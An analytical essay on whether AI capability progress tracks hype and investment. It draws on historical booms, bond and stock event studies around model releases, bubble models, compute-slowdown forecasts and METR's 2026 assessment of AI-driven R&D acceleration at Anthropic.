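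Chess programs improved largely because chips got faster, and the chip industry didn't depend on AI's reputation. Bell Labs and IBM also had their own money. So chess shows that a capability can keep improving after AI's reputation collapses, provided that inputs such as chips and money don't depend on that reputation.

Speech recognition is a more mixed case. Researchers score it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. When DARPA stopped funding its research programme in 1976, shared tests stopped too, for about a decade. US agencies then paid for new research and common tests, and error rates on sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary fell to a few per cent by the early 1990s, in the middle of the second AI winter. Error rates on recorded telephone conversations improved little for much of the 2000s, although there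 was no AI winter then. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a neural network to cut the rate on one such test from 27.4% to 18.5%.

These fields all measured their progress. Expert systems, which were programs that applied hand-written rules, left no comparable series of measurements. Their commercial failure did much to bring on the second AI winter, but nobody can say whether they kept improving after funding fell. A history that relies on surviving measurements will therefore make AI look more resilient than it was.

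### Moore's law as a forecast that helped itself come true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 had 16 billion in 2020, an average of one doubling every 26 months.

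Moore's law helped to bring about the progress it predicted. A new generation of chips needs new designs, materials and manufacturing machines at the same time, so a supplier that finishes two years early has nobody to sell to. From the early 1990s, the industry published roadmaps of what each part of the supply chain had to deliver and when. A company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had to meet it too. Coffman and Odlyzko call Moore's law a product of technology, economics and sociology rather than a law of nature, and Moore himself described it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

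The expectation that chip density would keep doubling sustained progress only by drawing in more research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that maintaining the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Expectation could not overcome physical limits, however. The industry had also expected processor clock speeds to keep rising, but they levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated.

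Along with the traffic claim, the Commerce Department's 1998 report showed the price of processing a million instructions per second falling from $230 in 1991 to $3.42 in 1997, halving about once a year. Intel supplied those numbers, so the reliable figure, like the unreliable one, came from a company with an interest in it. But anyone could check Intel's figure by buying a chip and comparing its speed with its price, whereas only UUNet could see the traffic on its own network.

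### Does the hype cycle describe what usually happens?

The consultancy Gartner has published its hype cycle since 1995. The curve starts at a "technology trigger", climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement. Read as an empirical claim, the hype cycle implies that most technologies pass through these stages in this order.

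Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer tested the model in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010). They objected that the curve combines a burst of expectations with the slower S-shaped rise of a technology's maturity, although the two have no common unit. They also followed technologies through successive editions of Gartner's own charts and found that many did not move as the model requires. A 2016 review by Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert found that studies measured hype differently and that the pattern appeared for only some technologies.

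Most technologies do not complete the hype cycle from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Michael Mullany, an investor who reviewed Gartner's annual hype cycle charts from 2000 onwards, reported in 2016 that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had completed it, and that many appeared for a single year and vanished. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment never recover. The exact shares depend on how each analyst defines a peak. But the cycle gives forecasters little reason to assume that AI must be due for a trough, or that it would be certain to recover from one.

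The vertical axis also shows expectations, so even a technology that followed the curve perfectly could improve steadily throughout, as chess programs did.

### Applying the cases to AI

AI capability scores resemble the chip figures more than UUNet's in one important way, because METR and ARC Prize run the models themselves. The resemblance to 1996 is in how the trend is extrapolated. The Information reported that AI task lengths were doubling every 3.6 months, which is close to the old internet figure and also comes from a short, fast period. Six years at that rate would be 20 doublings, enough to go from tasks that take a person a 40-hour week to tasks that take about 21,000 working years. Odlyzko could rule out the traffic claim because the number of users and their modem speeds set a ceiling. Task length has no such obvious ceiling, so the arithmetic doesn't refute the AI trend, though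 nobody could check it by timing people on tasks that long.

Commentators more often compare the spending in the two booms. IEEE ComSoc notes that US data centre investment more than quadrupled between early 2020 and the second quarter of 2025, from $9.5 billion to $40.4 billion, and reports that analysts worry about a repeat of the fibre mania. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, argues that the fundamentals look completely different. Whichever is right about investors' returns, the fibre boom shows that returns are a poor guide to technical progress, because the capacity of a single fibre rose about 100-fold in the four years that ended with fibre owners going bankrupt.

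Earlier booms are less useful for predicting how a crash would affect AI scores. Chess programs and research networks kept improving on modest budgets, while leading AI models need very large ones. The cases are also few, and people remember them because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often a measured trend continues after the excitement fades.

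## Do capability scores and market prices move together?

Optical fibre kept improving while the companies that owned it went bankrupt, but the technology and the companies' fortunes took years to diverge. The comparison is quicker for AI because developers release new models every few weeks and investors trade bonds and shares every day. Economists use event studies, which compare price movements around a dated event with movements at other times. AI shares don't consistently rise when impressive models are released, and measured progress doesn't consistently slow during market slumps. We would expect both patterns if scores and prices simply followed enthusiasm about AI.

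### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds instead of AI shares. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they put a higher value on future money in general. A government bond pays fixed sums, so its price doesn't depend on expected profits. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises.

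The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Halperin relies on standard theory when he prefers interest rates to share prices as a signal. That theory implies that yields should rise if investors come to expect an AI boom, and also if they come to fear extinction, since people who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell similarly, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

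Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows around them overlap. Suppose one model comes out on a Monday and another the following Monday. The Wednesday in between is two trading days after the first release and three before the second. The regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of a "two days after" effect and a "three days before" effect. It estimates each effect from all the releases together, then adds up the daily effects to get the total change.

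Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance alone would produce such a fall. In a permutation test, they replaced the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, which preserved the clustering of releases.

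They also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, to separate good news from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of "general artificial intelligence" moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of different bonds tested. Economists conventionally treat values below 0.05 as reasonable evidence against chance.

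| Releases | Random dates, 15 trading days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result is fairly strong for good news in the shorter window and weaker elsewhere. Its timing is a little hard to explain, because yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early, but METR, for example, got a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days before its public release.

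Other events could also be responsible. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1, and bank failures usually lead investors to buy government bonds. Leaving out any single date, including that one, made little difference, but the result lost statistical significance without certain pairs or trios of dates. After Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for stock market volatility, the tone of economic news and surprises in economic data, the fall around good-news releases remained significant for longer-dated bonds.

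The stock market reacted much less. Around most release dates, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved no differently than they did around random dates. Someone who used Nvidia's share price to gauge AI progress would have missed most of these releases.

### What investors might be reacting to

In the simplest economic model, everyone shares in the country's total consumption, and yields fall when people expect consumption to grow more slowly or see less chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance). To explain the data this way, each AI model release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. It is hard to believe that increasingly capable AI models made investors that much more pessimistic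 about growth or lowered their estimates of extreme outcomes that much, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations.

One explanation, from the economist Caleb Maresca, is that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds may expect to lose out even as the economy grows, so they save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save a large share of their gains, some of it in bonds. Howard Kung and colleagues argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. This last explanation fits less well, because the cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the good-news releases.

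None of the three explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. One possible reason is that the "bad" news wasn't bad. Metaculus also asked whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, and the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the study by adding many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones. Over all 47 models, the effect was roughly zero.

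Björkegren found that the bond market's reaction did not differ meaningfully with how well a model scored with users, how far it was behind the best model, or which way the Metaculus forecast moved. The forecast result conflicts with a later one from Andrews and Farboodi, who also report that adding Meta and DeepSeek to their list changes little. Both studies cover few events, and they use different lists of models, so neither is conclusive. But if a model's licence predicts the bond market's reaction better than its score does, investors may be responding to who will profit from AI rather than to how capable it has become.

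### Winners and losers among shares

A stock market index can stay flat while individual share prices make large movements in opposite directions. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked for such movements using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They combined weekly growth in the amount of text processed, money spent and number of users into one index of AI use. They then measured how closely each company's share price had followed this index over the previous 13 weeks.

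When companies are ranked by how closely their shares followed AI use, the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth by 1.7% over five trading days around 29 releases by five leading developers. Adjusting for standard influences on returns, such as company size and recent momentum, reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. The response to 36 releases by smaller developers was weaker.

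This is consistent with the finding that the S&P 500 hardly reacts, because a new model can make some companies look more valuable and others less so without changing the total. The companies affected are also surprising. AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD had some of the most negative.

Hype could produce the same pattern if people used AI more, and bought certain shares, whenever AI was in the news. Borri and colleagues tested this by controlling for Google searches about AI when they measured each company's exposure. The weekly gap in returns between the top and bottom fifths rose from 0.60% in their main analysis to 0.69%. Controlling for semiconductor shares instead reduced the gap to 0.35%, and leaving out the weeks of major releases reduced it to 0.34%. Investors therefore seem to respond to the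 actual use of AI as well as to publicity. But the returns cover only 108 weeks of a boom, and a group of companies can do well for that long by chance.

### When better AI lowers share prices

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On mathematics and science tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between market close on 24 January and 27 January.

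*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market's reaction to R1 with its reaction to Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best in the world, and the broad market fell by the same amount each time, but different companies took the losses.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
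|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −35.1% |

R1 frightened Nvidia's shareholders mainly because it was cheap. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (chunks of text), when OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while Stanford's AI Index estimated $79 million for GPT-4. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's reported costs. But if a leading model needed so little computing power, Nvidia might sell far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

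The number of chips that AI companies need is the number of tasks they run times the number of chips each task takes. If a better method cuts the chips per task by 90% and the number of tasks grows fivefold, demand for chips falls by half. If the number of tasks grows twentyfold, demand doubles. The technology improves by the same amount in both cases, so the effect on Nvidia depends on how much more AI people use once it is cheaper.

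Kimi K3's costs were no such surprise. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.8 times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5. It was a new competitor at existing prices, and this hurt companies like Zhipu AI most, because they sold similar models and had few other products. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have other large businesses, fell about 1%.

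The timing of the fall also suggests that R1's scores did not trigger it. DeepSeek published them on 20 January, and shares fell several days later, after figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated.

None of these falls cleanly measures a model's effect. Both windows overlapped with an earnings season, and the July 2026 window also included a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a re-escalation of the war between the US and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate these causes, and he warns that the falls aren't even upper limits on a model's effect, since other news could have raised prices. He also chose the windows using market commentary on when prices had moved, which makes a large movement more likely to appear.

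The fear about chips turned out to be wrong, at least for the next year and a half. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. OpenRouter processed 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 58 trillion a week in July 2026, although part of that growth reflects its own popularity. It would have been a mistake to read the 17% fall as bad news about AI capability, because such news didn't cause the fall, and both revenue and usage grew afterwards.

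### Measured progress during market slumps

The comparison also works in the other direction, by asking what happened to measured progress when sentiment fell. There are four candidates since 2022.

In 2022 the Nasdaq Composite lost about a third of its value, most of it by the end of June, as interest rates rose. Andrews and Farboodi note that the probability Metaculus users gave to human-level AI before 2040 climbed steeply from January to June. Measured capability also rose. METR's 50% time horizon was 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about five minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released the following March. AI could therefore advance during a bad year for technology shares, but investors that year were worried about inflation and interest rates, not about AI.

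The fall in market prices in January 2025 was about AI, but it was brief. Measured progress continued, and OpenAI's o3 followed in April with a time horizon of 110 minutes.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 led to disappointment with the technology itself. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects the headlines, including a New Scientist report that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown and a Financial Times article asking whether AI was hitting a wall. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

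Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from misleading comparisons. A New Scientist journalist pointed to MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 had scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. But MMLU was close to saturation by then, so another 42-point gain was impossible. Many reviewers also compared GPT-5 with rival models that were only months old, while they remembered GPT-4 as a leap from much older technology. OpenAI added to the disappointment with technical faults at the launch, the sudden withdrawal of its older models, and extravagant promises from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

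METR's time horizon rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4, and then to two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so progress on this measure became slightly faster. Obsolete sees a relative slowdown because the horizon grew 33-fold in the first step and 27-fold in the second, but the first step took 34 months and the second took 29.

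Obsolete also suggests that GPT-5's reception influenced policy, because President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon afterwards. That seems doubtful, since Nvidia had announced in July, before GPT-5's release, that the US government would grant the licences.

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores allows a comparison of the months before GPT-5 with the months after it.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Gain | Days since previous model | Gain per year |
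|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 233 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 7.9 | 210 | 13.7 |

The first interval includes the DeepSeek sell-off and the sharp fall in share prices over US tariffs in April 2025. The second starts with the headlines about AI hitting a wall. Measured progress was no slower after commentators announced a slowdown, and may have been slightly faster.

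The evidence that progress became slightly faster is weak. GPT-5 ends one interval and begins the other, so an error in its score shifts the two rates in opposite directions. If the tests underrated GPT-5 by one point relative to the other two models, the correct rates would be 13.0 points a year for the first interval and 12.0 for the second, which is a slowdown. GPT-5.4 Pro also uses more computing power on each answer than a standard model, which helps raise the second rate. Even so, progress continued at roughly 11 to 14 points a year.

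Development lags are a more serious limit. OpenAI had paid for most of the work on GPT-5 before its release disappointed anyone, and a model released a few weeks after a crash has usually finished most of its training before the crash. A slump that hurt progress would therefore affect the scores only after a delay. The slumps of 2025 were also too short and shallow to stop funding, so they can't show what would happen if funding stopped for two years. They do show that bad publicity and lower share prices don't reduce scores immediately, which counts against the idea that the scores are a by-product of current sentiment.

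The sell-off of late 2026 could become a better test. On 5 November, after the Democratic Party's victory in the midterm elections, Nvidia fell about 9% and AMD about 15% during the day, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared limits on new data centres, and higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller infrastructure companies to borrow. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its recent peak. On the morning of 25 November, the Nasdaq Composite was down another 4%, with Nvidia down nearly 9% and Anthropic 8%, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today*.

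The November updates from METR and Epoch AI showed no sign of slower progress, but they covered models trained before the sell-off began. UBS analysts estimated that possible construction pauses put about 30% of the US data centre capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk. If investors are right about that, the effect on capability scores would come in 2028 or later, and lower share prices in November 2026 would have been an early sign of slower progress rather than a response to it.

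### How a bubble and real progress can coexist

People often treat signs of real progress as evidence against a bubble, and signs of a bubble as evidence against progress. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set out why this is a mistake. They start from a standard way of splitting a price into two parts:

P = F + B

A share's price, P, is the sum of F, the value today of the profits that investors can reasonably expect, and B, the bubble, which people pay only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Suppose a share costs $100, of which $60 is F and $40 is B. The company's technology improves, and F rises by a fifth to $72. If the bubble bursts in the same year, the price falls to $72, and shareholders lose 28% even though the technology and the company's prospects both improved.

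A bubble can exist without foolish investors if it grows fast enough, on average, to reward people for holding it. If investors demand 10% a year and think there is a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts in any given year, it must grow by 1.10/0.80 − 1, or 37.5%, in each year that it survives. A price can therefore rise rapidly while the technology improves at a steady pace.

Progress can even hurt the investors who paid for it. Wang and Chen give a condition for an AI data centre to pay its way:

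yearly revenue ≥ (building cost / useful life) + running costs + (cost of capital × money invested)

Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run, and its investors want a 10% annual return. If its chips stay useful for five years, it needs $40 billion a year in revenue: $20 billion to recover the building cost, $10 billion to cover running costs and $10 billion for the return. If faster technical progress brings better chips that make them obsolete after three years, it needs about $53 billion a year, a third more.

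It is harder to say how much of today's AI valuations is a bubble (B), because nobody can observe fundamental value (F). Wang and Chen propose several tests. The most direct is to estimate F from profit forecasts and check whether the gap between price and estimate keeps growing. The weakness of this test is that a small change in the assumed profit margin can switch the result from overvalued to undervalued.

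Another test, called GSADF, looks only at how a price moves. In simplified form, it fits

change in y = α + β × (previous y)

where y is the logarithm of the price. A price that grows at a steady percentage rate has a β of zero. A β above zero means that the price grows faster the higher it gets, which can't last. The test repeats this over many different start and end dates to find out when any explosive period began and stopped. But it can't distinguish a bubble from a company whose profits really are exploding, which is exactly the point in dispute with Nvidia. To get round this, Wang and Chen recommend applying it to ratios such as price to sales as well as to prices.

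A third method, LPPL, looks for prices that accelerate while oscillating faster and faster, a pattern some physicists associate with approaching crashes. A newer version adds a measure of hype from news coverage. The last test applies the data centre condition to companies' actual spending and revenue.

Wang and Chen ran none of these tests. They describe the data and equations that a future study would need, and say that they present no new estimates. Their conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market is a reasonable judgement based on other people's evidence. They see the strongest case for high valuations among the leading chip companies, which already have large revenues and profits, and the weakest among application start-ups, speculative data centre projects and some highly valued private AI developers.

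Investors would learn more from running the tests than people tracking AI progress would, because none of the tests uses a capability score as an input. But investors would have to be careful with a positive result. In a 2019 study that Wang and Chen cite, Robin Greenwood and colleagues found that industries whose shares had soared were more likely to crash afterwards, but that their average returns weren't necessarily lower.

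## How much of the measured progress does investment pay for?

Investment's effect on capability scores is hard to measure because computing power, algorithms and research staff all grew together. Scores would almost certainly have risen much more slowly since 2019 without rapidly growing investment. Investment's role in the faster pace of the past year is more disputed, and the most detailed evidence comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026.

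### From share prices to trained models

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors demand for their money, and it falls when they are optimistic. If a company expects a new data centre to earn 12% a year, it will build when investors demand 10% but not when they demand 15%. Investor optimism therefore leads companies to build more, as well as raising their share prices.

Investor sentiment matters most to companies that spend more than they earn. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have paid for much of their construction with profits from older businesses such as advertising and software, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to sell shares. OpenAI describes its business as a loop in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy more computing power. Changes in investor sentiment should affect progress less when customers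 pay for a larger share of the spending.

In early 2026, customers were spending at a rate of about $330 billion a year with Nvidia alone, mostly on AI chips. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models, meaning the number of calculations used to create them, had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

That is faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing capacity that Bogaart and colleagues report, and the two rates can't both continue for long. Suppose a company's largest training run uses 5% of its computing power for the year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and total computing power 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year and reaches 80% after four years. Growth in training compute would then have to slow even if investors stayed enthusiastic.

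Investment also takes time to affect test scores. A company has to find a site with enough electricity, put up the buildings and install the chips, which typically takes one to three years. Training a leading model takes a few more months, and then the developer refines and tests it. A developer can shorten the delay by using an existing building, renting computers, or moving chips from serving customers to research. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in an empty factory in Memphis in 122 days. But if the average lag is two years, scores in late 2026 depend largely on what investors were willing to fund in late 2024.

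### How the inputs share the credit

Apart from training compute, models improve through better algorithms, better data and more running compute, which is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. A better algorithm acts like extra training compute because it reaches the same performance with fewer calculations. Researchers therefore combine the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

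Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes algorithms about 2.8 times as efficient each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in the same year, effective compute grows about 12.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 41% of that growth (ln 2.8 / ln 12.7) and training compute for the other 59%.

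*My picture of the present in AI* attributes a larger share of overall progress to algorithms, perhaps 60% or 80%, and the rest to training compute and spending on data. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models up to 2023 predicted text. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds.

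Investment also pays for part of the algorithmic share, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing the year before, and that most of its research computing went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released ones. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments, rather than of researchers, holds AI laboratories back. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. This is one person's rough guess, but if it is right, spending on experiments buys a lot of algorithmic progress.

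Some algorithms also help a company much more if it can afford large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the measured efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use.

The compute used to run models makes it even harder to tell how much progress investment pays for. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of capability. For three of them, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But developers introduced written-out reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute for running models within the same few months, so the scores can't show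 how much each contributed. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

### What would happen if computing power grew more slowly?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which a METR researcher co-wrote, models the time horizon as a result of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that spending on compute also improves the algorithms. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper concludes from this that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

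A simplified version shows why. Let g be the yearly growth rate of computing power. Good ideas get harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if researchers keep running more experiments. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then some multiple of g, say a × g. If the time horizon grows b times as fast as effective compute,

growth of time horizon = b × (g + a × g) = b × (1 + a) × g

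Halving g halves the growth of the time horizon, whatever the value of a. This holds even if algorithms account for 80% of progress, because algorithmic progress depends on experiments and so slows too.

Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months while computing power grows fivefold a year, and that growth in computing power then drops to twofold. The new doubling time is

4 × ln 5 / ln 2 ≈ 9.3 months

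The last column of the table shows how long it would take to go from tasks that take a person a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year, which is about 5.6 doublings.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Doubling time of the time horizon | From a work week to a work year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.0 months | 1.9 years |
| 3-fold | 5.9 months | 2.8 years |
| 2-fold | 9.3 months | 4.4 years |
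| 1.5-fold | 15.9 months | 7.5 years |
| None | never doubles | never |

The paper applies its model to OpenAI's projection of its own computing power. In one case, AI systems reach an 80% time horizon of one month seven years later than they would if the past trend continued. That result depends on OpenAI's plans as of 2025, which could change if its funding improves or worsens.

It is uncertain whether algorithms depend so completely on computing power. The paper describes its experimental evidence as limited. The steady growth from 2019 to 2025 can't settle the question either, because other inputs, such as the number of AI researchers, were growing over the same years. Separating their effects would require a period in which computing power grew faster or slower than before while the other inputs kept growing at the same rate.

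The slowdown would be smaller if half the growth in the time horizon would continue without any extra computing power. A four-month doubling time means three doublings a year. When growth in computing power falls from fivefold to twofold, 1.5 of those doublings are unaffected and the other 1.5 shrink to about 0.65, so the doubling time lengthens to 5.6 months. If 80% of the growth were independent of computing power, the doubling time would lengthen only to 4.5 months. A funding slump could therefore more than halve the pace of progress or barely affect it, depending on how much of the growth requires extra computing power, which nobody has tested well.

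The kind of computing power a company cuts also matters. In *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, Becker (2025) points out that the computing input could mean research spending, experiments or training runs. In a slump, a developer might postpone its largest training run and protect its experiments, or do the reverse.

The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems could speed up research enough for algorithms to keep improving on a fixed supply of chips. METR's study of Anthropic is directly relevant to that possibility.

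### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

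METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Size |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
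| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR was less sure how far it applied to broader, vaguer work, and listed AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check as one reason the estimate could be too high. It also noted that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the estimate could also be too low.

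Given the 1.4 figure, the baseline may be wrong. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the two explanations that METR considered. One is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If scores rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. But if the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, the ratio is only 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

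Much of the acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

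METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This leaves open how much training compute contributes to progress in general. If training compute grew fivefold in each of two years, it contributed to progress in both, but it couldn't explain why progress was faster in the second.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model whose gains the company attributed to human research without significant help from AI. Interviewees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there were signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

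The surveys gave much larger numbers. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR's earlier trial, in which programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, is another reason for caution.

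### Redactions and the share listing

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and some did. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret even the full evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

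Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure, which matters most for deciding how much of the acceleration came from investment.

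The study appeared while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, which were trading by 25 November. Investors would probably welcome a doubling in the speed of a company's research, so Anthropic had a financial reason to like the result. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August was more modest, stating that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the company did exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report had understated the speedup.

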